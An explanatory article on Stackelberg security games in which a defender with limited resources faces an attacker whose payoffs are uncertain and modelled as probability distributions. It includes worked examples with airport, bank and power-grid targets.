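# Security games with uncertain attacker payoffs: representing an attacker's unknown aims as a probability distribution

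## What is a security game, and what might the defender not know?

A security game is a mathematical model in which a defender has too few resources to protect every target, and an attacker chooses which target to attack. The resources may be police dogs or air marshals, and the targets airport terminals or flights. Security agencies have used the model to make real schedules. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists a program that began randomising road checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007, another that has scheduled US federal air marshals since 2009, and a third that plans Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and other ports. Such programs need numbers for what the attacker wants, but the defender usually has only rough guesses. One remedy is to replace each guess with a probability distribution.

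### Targets, coverage and payoffs

The defender assigns a limited number of resources to a larger number of targets. Repeating the same assignment every day would leave the same targets open, so the defender draws each day's assignment at random, with fixed probabilities. Those probabilities determine each target's coverage, c(t), which is the probability that at least one resource protects target t when the attack comes. If any resource can guard any single target, the coverages can take any values between 0 and 1 that sum to no more than the number of resources. Real schedules often have further constraints. For example, an air marshal who flies out has to fly back, and so covers flights in pairs.

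A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. In the basic model payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether a resource is there, so each target needs four numbers: D_cov(t) and D_unc(t) for the defender, with the target covered and uncovered, and A_cov(t) and A_unc(t) for the attacker. An attack on target t then has these expected payoffs:

Defender: D(t) = c(t) × D_cov(t) + (1 − c(t)) × D_unc(t)

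Attacker: A(t) = c(t) × A_cov(t) + (1 − c(t)) × A_unc(t)

The model's one restriction is that protecting a target t helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so D_cov(t) is greater than D_unc(t), and A_unc(t) is greater than A_cov(t).

Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two resources. The table shows the payoffs for each target and the coverage they find to be optimal. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

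| Target | D_cov | D_unc | A_cov | A_unc | Coverage | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −2 | −10 | −5 | 10 | 0.67 | 0 | −4.67 |

The coverage makes all four targets equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender loses about nine times as much from an attack on target 4 as from an attack on target 1.

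### Committing to a random plan

Most work on security games treats them as Stackelberg games, in which the defender commits to a plan first and the attacker observes it before acting. The attacker watches the checkpoints long enough to learn how often each one operates, but not which ones will operate on the day of the attack. The attacker then picks the target with the highest A(t), which is the attacker's best response.

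*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show why committing first can be an advantage. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays Up, which gives a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down first, the follower's better reply is Right and the leader gets 2. Committing to a random plan of 49% Up and 51% Down raises the leader's expected payoff to 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, because the follower still prefers Right (0.51 against 0.49). Plans closer to an even split push this towards 2.5. The advantage requires that the leader cannot back out, that the follower sees the plan, and that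 the draw itself stays secret. If the leader announced the result of the draw before the follower moved, the follower would respond to the announced action and the leader could not expect more than 2.

At exactly 50–50, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 only if the follower chooses Right. The usual solution concept, strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker plays a best response and breaks ties in the defender's favor, and that the defender chooses the best plan given this behavior. In the four-target game, the attacker therefore hits target 1 and the defender expects −0.5.

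The defender can do almost as well without relying on the attacker to break ties in the defender's favour, which is the standard justification for this seemingly odd assumption. If the defender moves one percentage point of coverage from target 1 and spreads it over the other three, the attacker strictly prefers target 1 and the defender's payoff falls by only 0.01. Smaller shifts reduce it by less. If ties are instead assumed to go against the defender, no plan is best, because the defender can get as close to −0.5 as desired but drops to −4.67 at the tie.

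This defence has limits, as Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*. Ties are common in security games because algorithms that waste no coverage tend to make the attacker's options equally attractive, and scheduling constraints can rule out the small shift. In their example, with one resource and schedules that cover fixed groups of targets, the defender's nominal equilibrium payoff is −1/3. No small adjustment gets the defender above about −2/3, but a quite different plan gets close to −1/2.

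More generally, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that for almost all payoffs in Stackelberg games, the optimal commitment is unique, and if it is randomised, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. This problem does not arise in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The theorem concerns payoffs drawn independently for every combination of actions. All but the smallest security games repeat the same few payoffs across many assignments, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. They still carry a similar risk, because a defender can usually get near the payoff predicted for the optimal commitment, but only by choosing a strategy close to one where a slight change in the attacker's choice would substantially lower the defender's payoff.

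Some attackers cannot observe the defender's plan before they act. The players then in effect move simultaneously, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. An, Kiekintveld and Jiang, in *Stackelberg Games with Applications to Security*, work through a case with two targets and one defensive resource. If the attacked target is covered, the defender gets 1 at target 1 or 2 at target 2, and the attacker gets −1 at either. If it is uncovered, the defender gets −1 at target 1 or −2 at target 2, and the attacker gets 1 or 2 respectively. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender covers targets 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the attacker hits target 1 with probability 2/3, and the defender's expected payoff is 0. If the defender instead commits to a plan that the attacker observes, the best coverage is the same. Both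 targets are then equally good for the attacker, who breaks the tie by hitting target 2, so the defender's expected payoff is 0.4.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, prove that the defender's Stackelberg plan is also a Nash plan whenever the attacker hits one target and any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. In those games, the defender can use the Stackelberg plan without knowing whether the attacker is watching. Without the condition on coverage, the Stackelberg plan was still a Nash plan in more than 94% of their random ten-target games with a single attack. The two plans differ much more often when the attacker can hit several targets at once.

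### Incomplete information and Harsanyi's types

So far the model has assumed complete information, meaning that every player knows every player's payoffs. Commitment weakens this assumption for the attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues note that an attacker who sees the defender's plan can respond to it without knowing the defender's payoffs, except when breaking ties. An attacker who can't see the plan has to work it out from those payoffs, which is much less plausible. The defender, however, still needs the attacker's payoffs to compute the plan.

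A small error about the attacker's payoffs can change which target is attacked. Suppose the defender in the four-target game assumes that the attacker values a successful attack on target 4 at 10, but the true value is 10.3. Under the coverage in the table, attacking target 4 then gives the attacker an expected payoff of 0.1, while attacking any other target still gives 0. The attacker therefore chooses target 4, and the defender's expected payoff falls from −0.5 to −4.67. The attacker still chooses target 4 if the defender makes the one-point shift that settled the tie and spreads it evenly over the other three targets.

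A player who does not know another player's payoffs has incomplete information. The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard treatment in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), which distinguishes it from imperfect information, or ignorance of moves that players or chance have already made. Security games have both. The attacker has imperfect information about which assignment the defender drew that morning, and the defender has incomplete information about what the attacker wants.

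Harsanyi faced an infinite regress. If neither player knows the other's payoffs, my choice depends on what I believe about your payoffs, but also on what I think you believe about mine, on what I think you think I believe about yours, and so on. He replaced this regress with a lottery. Before play starts, nature draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that all players know. A type fully specifies a player's payoffs and beliefs, and each player sees only their own. This turns a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information, in which everyone knows the rules but each player has only partly observed a chance move. Game theorists already knew how to handle such games.

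In a security game the device is simpler, since the attacker sees the plan and has no need to guess at the defender's beliefs. An attacker type is one full specification of the attacker's payoffs. The defender holds a prior, a probability distribution over attacker types before any attack. Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, set out the order of play:

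1. The defender commits to a random plan.
2. Nature draws an attacker type from the prior.
3. The attacker, who knows this type, observes the plan.
4. The attacker hits the target with the highest expected payoff for that type.

This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender now maximises an average over types, in which each type counts in proportion to its prior probability and contributes the defender's payoff at the target that type would hit. (Adding up the prior probabilities of all the types that would hit a given target yields its attack probability.)

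If the defender assigns probability 0.1 to the attacker type that values target 4 at 10.3 and 0.9 to the original type, the plan in the table has an expected payoff of 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−4.67), or about −0.92. Changing the coverage of targets 1 to 4 to 0.496, 0.332, 0.499 and 0.673 brings the expected payoff back to about −0.50, because target 1 is then a best response for both types and ties are again broken in the defender's favor. This change moves less than one percentage point of coverage, mostly from target 1 to target 4. A defender who relied on a single best guess of 10 for the attacker's value of target 4 would have no reason to make it.

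Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, stresses that the mathematics of nature's draw can represent either a real initial chance event, whose result some players do not see, or incomplete information, where nothing was drawn. A transit authority facing thousands of possible fare dodgers may well think of a type as a draw from a population. A counter-terrorism agency facing one organisation cannot, because that organisation has particular aims and the prior describes only the agency's uncertainty about them. The optimal plan is the same in both cases, but different kinds of evidence could support the prior.

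### Payoffs, capability, observation and reasoning

A defender may be uncertain about an attacker's capabilities as well as its payoffs. Harsanyi lists three things a player may not know: what physical outcome the players' choices produce, how much each player values the outcomes, and which choices each player has. He then reduces all three to ignorance of payoffs. In his example, an army does not know how many guns the enemy has. The model can include the option of firing a given number of guns, but give it a payoff so low that an enemy without those guns would never choose it. Similarly, an attacker who cannot get a weapon into terminal 3 can be modeled as a type with a very low payoff there. The reduction is mathematically sound, but a defender choosing the payoffs should still consider capabilities and aims separately, since evidence about what a group can build reveals little about what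 it wants to hit.

Types can also represent whether there is an attacker at all. Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, model a network user who asks for greater access privileges and may be legitimate or an intruder. In their model, the type also changes the defender's payoffs, because granting the request helps the system if the user is legitimate and harms it if the user is an intruder.

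The defender may also not know what the attacker has observed. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, include two problems under this heading: the guards may not carry out the plan exactly, and the attacker may misjudge the coverage they do provide. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest a model in which the attacker sees the plan with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. This model is the Stackelberg game when the probability is 1 and a simultaneous-move game when it is 0.

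Finally, the attacker may reason badly. Even when the defender knows the attacker's payoffs and the attacker sees the plan clearly, the attacker can fail to choose the best target. Quantal response models allow for this by making better targets more likely to be chosen, but not certain. Mistakes can sometimes be modeled as unusual preferences. Nguyen and colleagues note that planning against an attacker who may choose any target within a fixed margin of the best is equivalent to a special case of planning under payoff uncertainty.

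### Why the attacker's payoffs are hard to know

The defender can ask colleagues how much harm losing a terminal would do, but can't ask the attacker what attacking it would be worth. Kiekintveld and colleagues write that it is hard to predict how attackers will weigh casualties, economic damage and media exposure when choosing targets. An and colleagues add symbolic value to the list, and observe that neither side need care what the other spends, whether on security or on the attack. A landmark with few visitors might matter much more to a group that wants publicity than to a defender concerned with casualties. Even if both sides agree on what is at stake, their attitudes to risk can differ. Harsanyi notes that one player may know that another prefers more money to less, but not how large a gamble the other would take to get it. Similarly, the defender in a security game may not know how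 high a chance of capture the attacker will accept for a given reward.

A zero-sum model removes uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs by setting the payoff at every target to the negative of the defender's. This makes the mathematics much easier, because the Stackelberg and Nash plans coincide. Huang and Zhu recommend the model as a worst-case analysis for a defender who does not know the attacker's payoffs. The resulting plan guarantees the defender at least the value the model calculates, whatever the attacker wants.

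The guarantee can leave the defender with a larger expected loss than necessary. If the defender treats the four-target game as zero-sum, one resource stays permanently at target 4, which limits the expected loss to 2 if the other resource gives enough cover to the remaining targets. Knowing the attacker's real payoffs would have cut the loss to 0.5. The zero-sum model also makes the strange prediction that, with the second resource spread suitably over the other three targets, the attacker will attack target 4, even though it is fully guarded, because the defender still loses most there. The attacker in the table would get −5 from that attack, the attacker's worst possible payoff.

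## How does a distribution over payoffs become a forecast of where the attack will fall?

With only a few attacker types, the defender finds each target's attack probability by adding up the prior probabilities of the types that would attack it. If the payoffs can fall anywhere in a range, there are infinitely many types and the sum becomes an integral. Kiekintveld and colleagues set out this continuous version in 2011.

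### A short list of types

Earlier models represented the uncertainty as a short list of attacker types. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) gave an exact algorithm for a leader who is unsure which of several types of adversary it faces. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) also assumes a finite set of types. A list suits a defender who can name distinct opponents. *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty* (Yin and Tambe, 2012) mentions road security, where each type could be a criminal who wants to follow a particular route.

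They also give an example with one guard and two targets. Type 1, with prior probability 0.84, gains nothing from a successful attack on target 2. Type 2, with prior probability 0.16, values success at both targets equally. Both types get −1 if they meet the guard.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Type 1, uncovered | Type 2, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
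| Target 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the probability that the guard is at target 1 (otherwise the guard is at target 2). Type 2 prefers target 1 until x reaches 1/2, and type 1 prefers it until x reaches 2/3. The forecast therefore depends on whether x is below 1/2, between 1/2 and 2/3, or above 2/3.

| Coverage of target 1 | Attack probability at target 1 | Defender expects | Highest value in the range |
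|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | 1 | x | 0.5 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 0.84 | 0.16 + 0.52x | 0.507 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | 1 − 2x | just under −0.33 |

The best plan is x = 2/3, where type 1 is indifferent between the two targets and breaks the tie in the defender's favour. One more percentage point of coverage at target 1 would make type 1 attack target 2, and the defender's payoff would drop from 0.507 to about −0.35.

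Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove the general version of this pattern in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*. The leader's expected payoff changes linearly with the plan as long as every type's best response stays the same, but it can jump when a type switches. A linear function peaks at the edge of its region, so the best plan against a short list of types usually leaves at least one type close to switching, and small errors in the payoffs can still change that type's response.

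### A density for each payoff

Often the defender is unsure about an amount, and a short list of possible values would be unnatural. An analyst may think that a successful attack on a terminal is worth between 2 and 10 to the attacker and have no reason to favour any figure in that range. Kiekintveld and colleagues let the analyst express this belief directly, using two probability densities for each target t. One is for A_cov(t), the attacker's payoff if the target is covered, and the other is for A_unc(t), the payoff if it is not. The area under a density between two values is the probability that the payoff lies between them. Their examples are uniform densities, which are flat over an interval, and Gaussian (normal) densities. The defender's own payoffs remain fixed numbers. Drawing one value from every density gives one complete attacker type.

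The densities should satisfy the basic model's restriction that the attacker prefers an uncovered target to a covered one. Normal densities always give some probability to attacker types that violate it. If the two payoffs at a target have means 2 apart and standard deviations of 1.5, about 17% of independent draws produce a type that prefers the target covered. Uniform densities over intervals that do not overlap avoid this problem.

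For a given plan, the value of attacking target t is

X(t) = c(t) × A_cov(t) + (1 − c(t)) × A_unc(t)

This is the earlier formula for the attacker's expected payoff, but the payoffs in it are now random from the defender's point of view. The attacker knows them, sees one number for each target and chooses the largest. The attack probability of target t is therefore the probability that X(t) comes out on top:

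a(t) = P[ X(t) > X(s) for every other target s ]

The defender chooses coverage to maximise the expected payoff at each target, weighted by its attack probability:

Defender's expected payoff = Σ a(t) × D(t)

Coverage affects this sum through both D(t), the loss from an attack on the target, and a(t), because more coverage makes a target less attractive relative to the others.

If the payoff densities are continuous, exact ties between targets have probability zero. The defender then no longer has to assume that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, an assumption that Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) call "not intuitive in adversarial games" in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*.

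### From densities to attack probabilities

Kiekintveld and colleagues derive the attack probability from the payoff densities. In the steps below, c is the coverage of target t, and f_cov and f_unc are the densities of the attacker's payoffs at t when it is covered and uncovered.

1. Scale each payoff by the chance of receiving it. A covered payoff of −8 at a target with 25% coverage contributes −2 to the attacker's expected payoff. In general a contribution of x comes from a payoff of x/c, so its density is f_cov(x/c)/c. Dividing by c keeps the total probability at 1. The uncovered payoff works the same way, with 1 − c in place of c.

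2. Add the two contributions. For the total to be r, the covered part must be some x and the uncovered part r − x. Integrating over every x gives the density of X(t):

   g_t(r) = ∫ [f_cov(x/c) / c] × [f_unc((r − x)/(1 − c)) / (1 − c)] dx

3. Find the probability that a rival target s is worth less than r to the attacker. This is the area under that target's density to the left of r:

   G_s(r) = ∫ g_s(y) dy, from −∞ to r

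4. Target t wins with value r if X(t) is r and every rival is below r. Multiply these together and integrate over all possible values of r:

   a(t) = ∫ g_t(r) × Π G_s(r) dr, where the product runs over every target s other than t

If c is 0 or 1, the attacker can receive only one of the two payoffs, and g_t is the density of that payoff.

The products rely on two independence assumptions. Step 2 requires the covered and uncovered payoffs at a given target to be independent. Step 4 requires the values of different targets to be independent, which fails if a single motive, such as a wish for publicity, raises several of them together. In that case, a(t) is still defined as the probability that X(t) is highest, but the integral no longer gives that probability.

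For example, suppose that, under some plan, the defender thinks X(1) and X(2) are each uniform on 4 to 6, while X(3) is uniform on 0 to 10. All three have a mean of 5. If X(3) is above 6, which has probability 0.4, target 3 is certain to be the best. If X(3) is between 4 and 6, which has probability 0.2, target 3 is the best a third of the time. If X(3) is below 4, target 3 is never the best. The integral therefore gives target 3 an attack probability of 0.4 + 0.2/3, or about 0.47, and each of the others about 0.27. A model that used only the means would rate the three targets as equally attractive.

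The uncertain target is the most likely to be attacked in this forecast because the attacker ignores it when its value is low and chooses it when its value is high. An analyst who gives a wide density to a poorly understood target can therefore raise its attack probability without any evidence that attackers prefer it. The figure of 0.47 reflects the defender's knowledge, because any actual attacker whose payoffs fit the model has one best target and attacks it.

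Coverage also changes the spread of X(t). If the payoffs are independent and normal, X(t) is normal too, with variance c² × Var(A_cov) + (1 − c)² × Var(A_unc). If both payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, X(t) has a standard deviation of 1 at zero coverage and about 0.71 at 50%. With two targets, the probability of an attack on one is the probability that its X(t) exceeds the other's, which can be looked up in a standard normal table.

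Kiekintveld and colleagues found no tractable analytic solution for the general case, so they approximate the integral numerically or estimate it by simulation. In the simulation, they draw many attacker types, find the best target for each and count how often each target is best. Simulation works even when the payoffs are not independent, provided the defender can draw from their joint distribution.

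Adversarial risk analysis, a branch of decision theory that advises one side facing an intelligent opponent, uses the same forecasting step. In *Insider threat modeling* (2019), the defender treats the attacker's utility function and probabilities as random and solves the attacker's decision problem with them. The attacker's best action is then also random, and its distribution is the forecast. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) does the same, with a separate distribution over attacks for each decision the defender might make. Both include uncertainty about the attacker's beliefs as well as the attacker's aims. In the security game, the attacker sees the coverage, so the defender needs only a distribution over payoffs.

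### Two targets and one guard: an illustration

This illustrative example is small enough to solve by hand. One guard covers target 1 with probability c and target 2 with probability 1 − c. A foiled attack is worth 0 to both sides. The defender loses 10 from a successful attack on target 1 and 4 from one on target 2. The attacker gains V from a successful attack on target 1 and 4 from one on target 2. The defender does not know V and treats it as uniformly distributed between 2 and 10.

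An attack on target 1 succeeds with probability 1 − c, so on average the attacker gains (1 − c)V and the defender loses 10(1 − c). An attack on target 2 succeeds with probability c, so on average the attacker gains 4c and the defender loses 4c.

First suppose the defender uses a point-estimate model and fixes V at its mean of 6. The attacker is then indifferent between the targets when 6(1 − c) = 4c, which gives c = 0.6. With less coverage at target 1, the attacker hits it and the defender expects to lose more than 4. At c = 0.6, the attacker breaks the tie by hitting target 2, and the defender expects to lose 2.4. More coverage at target 1 would leave target 2 more exposed, so 0.6 is the best plan in this model.

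Under the distribution, half of the attacker types have V above 6 and attack target 1, causing a loss of 4. The other half attack target 2, causing a loss of 2.4. The expected loss is 3.2, a third more than the point-estimate model predicts.

To find a better plan, the defender needs the attack probability at every c. The attacker hits target 1 when (1 − c)V is greater than 4c, or in other words when V is greater than 4c/(1 − c). This threshold lies between 2 and 10 when c is between 1/3 and 5/7. In that range,

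a(1) = [10 − 4c/(1 − c)] / 8

Expected loss = a(1) × 10(1 − c) + (1 − a(1)) × 4c = 10.5 − 20.5c + 2/(1 − c)

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when 2/(1 − c)² = 20.5. This gives c ≈ 0.688 and an expected loss of about 2.81. If c is below 1/3, every type attacks target 1 and the loss is at least 6.67. If c is above 5/7, every type attacks target 2 and the loss is more than 2.86.

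| Coverage of target 1 | Attack probability at target 1 | Loss if target 1 is hit | Loss if target 2 is hit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 3.20 |
| 0.667 | 0.25 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 2.83 |
| 0.688 | 0.15 | 3.12 | 2.75 | 2.81 |
| 0.714 | 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Starting from c = 0.6, one more percentage point of coverage at target 1 reduces the expected loss by about 0.08. Attackers who still choose target 1 succeed less often, which lowers the loss by 0.05. About 3% of types switch to target 2, where an attack causes a smaller loss, and this lowers the expected loss by another 0.05. Target 2 has less protection than before, which raises the expected loss by 0.02. The point-estimate model leaves out the first two effects because it predicts no attacks on target 1.

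The point-estimate plan does badly even when the defender's estimate is very good. If V were uniform on 5.9 to 6.1, half the types would still prefer target 1 at c = 0.6, and the expected loss would still be 3.2. Raising c to 0.604 would deter all of them and cut the loss to about 2.42. With so little uncertainty, adding a small safety margin works nearly as well as optimizing over the full distribution. When V can be anywhere from 2 to 10, the defender needs the distribution to choose the size of the margin. The best plan then leaves a 15% chance of an attack on target 1, because deterring the last few types would expose target 2 too much.

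A short list of types can also give the defender most of the benefit. Suppose the defender replaces the uniform distribution with two equally likely types, V = 4 and V = 8. The best plan against them is c = 2/3, which has an expected loss of 2.83 under the full distribution, close to the optimum. The forecast is still wrong, because the two-type model predicts a loss of 2.67 and no attacks on target 1, while under the full distribution a quarter of the attacks would fall there.

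The gain over a fully cautious defender is also small in this example. At c = 5/7 an attack on either target causes a loss of about 2.86, so the defender can guarantee that figure without knowing anything about V. Using the distribution reduces the average loss by only 0.05, and the loss is 3.12 if the attacker hits target 1. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) gives a general inequality of this kind for computer networks, where the defender has a distribution over the attacker's beliefs about which nodes are protected. The best plan under the distribution has an expected attack success rate no higher than the lowest rate the defender can guarantee against the most damaging attacker policy. The expected rate can be strictly lower when the attacker's best response shifts abruptly as beliefs change. The inequality holds because an average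 cannot exceed a maximum, and it assumes that the distribution is right.

### Why the attacker's payoffs cannot be averaged first

To forecast the attack, the defender should work out what each attacker type would do and then average the results. A defender who uses a point estimate averages V first and then works out what the attacker would do. The two methods can give different results because the attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff, and the average of the larger of two uncertain numbers is at least as great as the larger of their averages, and usually greater.

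At c = 0.6 in the two-target example, each target is worth 2.4 to the attacker on average, so the averaged attacker expects 2.4. The real attacker chooses target 1 only when V is above 6, and target 1 is then worth 3.2 on average. Otherwise the real attacker chooses target 2, which is worth 2.4. The real attacker therefore expects 2.8, and the extra 0.4 comes entirely from knowing V before choosing. The defender's loss rises from 2.4 to 3.2 for the same reason. In a game that is not zero-sum, the two increases need not be equal.

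Averaging can also produce an attacker who matches none of the types. In Yin and Tambe's example, success at target 2 is worth 0 to type 1 and 1 to type 2, and the average attacker values it at 0.16. A defender who plans against this average covers target 1 with probability 0.633, predicts an attack there, and expects a payoff of 0.633. But type 2 attacks target 2 under this plan, so the defender's expected payoff is actually 0.489. A plan that treats the types separately gets 0.507.

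The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying all of one type's payoffs by 10 doesn't change how that type ranks the targets, so it would behave the same way, but it would have ten times the influence on the average. If type 2's payoffs in the example were ten times larger, the averaged attacker would be indifferent at a coverage of 0.547, and the defender would move the guard accordingly. The attack probabilities under any given plan would not change, because they depend only on which target each type ranks first.

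Averaging the payoffs gives the right forecast when every attacker type would choose the same target as the average attacker. In the two-target example, this happens when c is below 1/3 or above 5/7. But the defender's best plans tend to lie where types choose different targets, or where a small change in the plan would make them do so, and a defender who has only the average payoffs cannot tell where that is.

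### When averaging does no harm

Averaging would also be right if neither side learned V until after the attack, perhaps because V depends on how many people happen to be in the terminal. An attacker who cares only about the average would then treat V as 6, and the point-estimate plan would be correct. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies this kind of uncertainty, in which the environment determines the payoffs only after both players have chosen. He distinguishes it from the problem of a leader who does not know the game's payoff parameters.

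Even then, the mean is enough only if the attacker is indifferent to risk. One way Sinha measures a risky payoff X is by its entropic utility, −(1/θ) × log E[exp(−θX)], where a larger θ gives more weight to bad outcomes. At c = 0.6, an attack on target 1 is worth 0.4V, which is uniform on 0.8 to 4 and has a mean of 2.4. With θ = 1, its entropic utility is only about 2.0, so the attacker strictly prefers the certain 2.4 at target 2. If c were slightly lower, the attacker would randomise between the targets, because a small chance of attacking target 1 would raise the average payoff while adding little risk. Sinha shows more generally that a risk-averse attacker may strictly prefer to randomise. In his model, attack probabilities can therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1 even when the defender knows the attacker's preferences perfectly.

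Unlike the attacker's payoffs, the defender's own payoffs do not affect the forecast for a given coverage, because the attacker's choice depends only on the coverage and the attacker's payoffs. The defender's loss enters after that choice, multiplied by the probability of the attack and the probability that it succeeds. A defender who is unsure whether a successful attack on target 1 would cause a loss of 5 or 15 can therefore use 10, provided the two are equally likely and unrelated to the attacker's type. In Yin and Tambe's formulation, the attacker also responds to the plan using the attacker's payoffs alone, and the defender then averages the resulting payoff over everything uncertain.

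The condition that the two sides' payoffs are unrelated can fail when a common cause affects both. Suppose in the two-target example that a crowded terminal means both more damage for the defender and a greater prize for the attacker, so that the defender's loss from a successful attack on target 1 is V + 4. This loss still averages 10 across all attacker types, but at c = 0.6 only types with V above 6 attack target 1, and for those types it averages 12. The expected loss under the plan is therefore 3.6, compared with 3.2 when the defender's loss is always 10. The best coverage of target 1 rises from 0.688 to 5/7 (about 0.714), the point at which no type attacks it.

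## Why might one adversary use different tactics against different targets?

So far the attacker has chosen only where to attack. Attackers also choose which tactics to use, and the same adversary might steal from a bank but sabotage a power grid. There are four possible explanations. The attacker may have one fixed motive, with different tactics serving it best at different targets. The targets may have different defences. The attacker may want different things from different targets. Or the defender may have mistaken several attackers for one. A defender who picks the wrong explanation can misjudge how the attacker will react to new protection.

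### Payoffs for pairs of target and tactic

The defender models tactics by assigning the attacker a payoff for each pair of target and tactic, instead of for each target. Each pair then has its own attack probability. The defender also needs its own payoff for each pair, because theft and sabotage at the same bank do different kinds of harm.

Suppose an attacker cares about money and disruption, and a successful attack scores as follows on each. The numbers are illustrative.

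| Target and tactic | Money | Disruption | Payoff with weight w on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, theft | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8w |
| Bank, sabotage | 1 | 7 | 7 − 6w |
| Grid, theft | 2 | 1 | 1 + w |
| Grid, sabotage | 0 | 9 | 9 − 9w |

The attacker puts weight w on money and 1 − w on disruption, so bank theft is worth 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w, and the other payoffs are calculated the same way. At the bank, theft beats sabotage when w exceeds 5/14, or about 0.36. At the grid, theft beats sabotage only when w exceeds 0.8. An attacker with w between those values steals from the bank and sabotages the grid. The attacker's motives are the same at both targets, but the bank has far more money to take.

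*Incentive-Based Modeling and Inference of Attacker Intent, Objectives, and Strategies* (Liu, Zang and Yu, 2005) uses a weighted sum of this kind to model an attacker who floods a website with traffic. One term is the share of the network link that the attack traffic fills, and the other is the share of legitimate traffic that it displaces. A weight α sets how much the attacker cares about each.

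Pairs can also distinguish the node an attacker strikes by from the node the attacker wants to affect. *Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Attacks* (2023) models an attacker who strikes one node of a control network to disturb a distant one. The defender has a separate probability distribution over the intended victim for each node where the attack might start, so it can account for attackers who start in different places tending to have different aims. The defender uses these distributions to decide which nodes to monitor.

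### Other causes of the same behaviour

An attacker may use different tactics against targets that offer identical rewards if their defences differ. For example, if two banks both have the scores in the table, an attacker with w = 0.5 values theft at 6 and sabotage at 4 at either bank. If one bank installs fraud controls that stop half of all thefts, and a failed theft is worth nothing, the expected value of theft there falls to 3, so the attacker sabotages that bank and steals from the other. A guard who stops both tactics equally often would not have this effect, because both payoffs would shrink in the same proportion.

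Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations of website flooding. They compared an attack by 10 machines sending 201.3 kilobits per second each with one by 30 machines sending 67.1 each, which produced the same total traffic. The defending routers limited traffic that seemed to cause congestion. The 30 slower machines did more damage when the routers' target for dropped packets was 7%, but the 10 faster machines did more when it was 3%. An observer who saw one attacker use both methods might infer that its aim had changed, when it had only adapted to the routers' settings.

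An attacker may also have different aims at different targets. A group might rob banks for its own profit and sabotage the grid because a government has ordered it to. In the example, this group would have w = 1 at the bank and w = 0 at the grid, so no single weight would describe it. The attacker type must then include a weight for each target or kind of target.

Finally, the attacks may come from two groups, one with w = 0.9 and the other with w = 0.2. If each can make only one attack, the first steals from the bank and the second sabotages the grid. A defender who cannot tell them apart sees the same record as before.

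The explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose the bank moves most of its money out of reach, so that the money score for theft falls from 10 to 2. For an attacker with w = 0.5 everywhere, bank theft would now be worth 2 and bank sabotage would still be worth 4, so any further attack on the bank would be sabotage. The group that robs banks purely for profit would keep stealing there, because theft still yields more money than sabotage. So would the group with w = 0.9, if the bank were its only available target. Arresting the bank thieves would distinguish the last two cases, because the attacks on the grid would end if one group was responsible for both and continue unchanged if there were two groups.

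### How a shared motive links the targets

If the defender does not know w, they can place a prior on it, as they would for any other unknown payoff. How to choose that prior, whether by expert judgement or otherwise, is a separate problem. Suppose w is uniform between 0 and 1, and the same attacker will attack both targets. The probability of each of the four combinations is then the length of the corresponding interval of w. The last column shows the probabilities the defender would get by treating the choices at the two targets as independent.

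| At the bank | At the grid | Values of w | Probability | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Sabotage | below 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Theft | Sabotage | 0.36 to 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Theft | Theft | above 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Sabotage | Theft | none | 0 | 0.07 |

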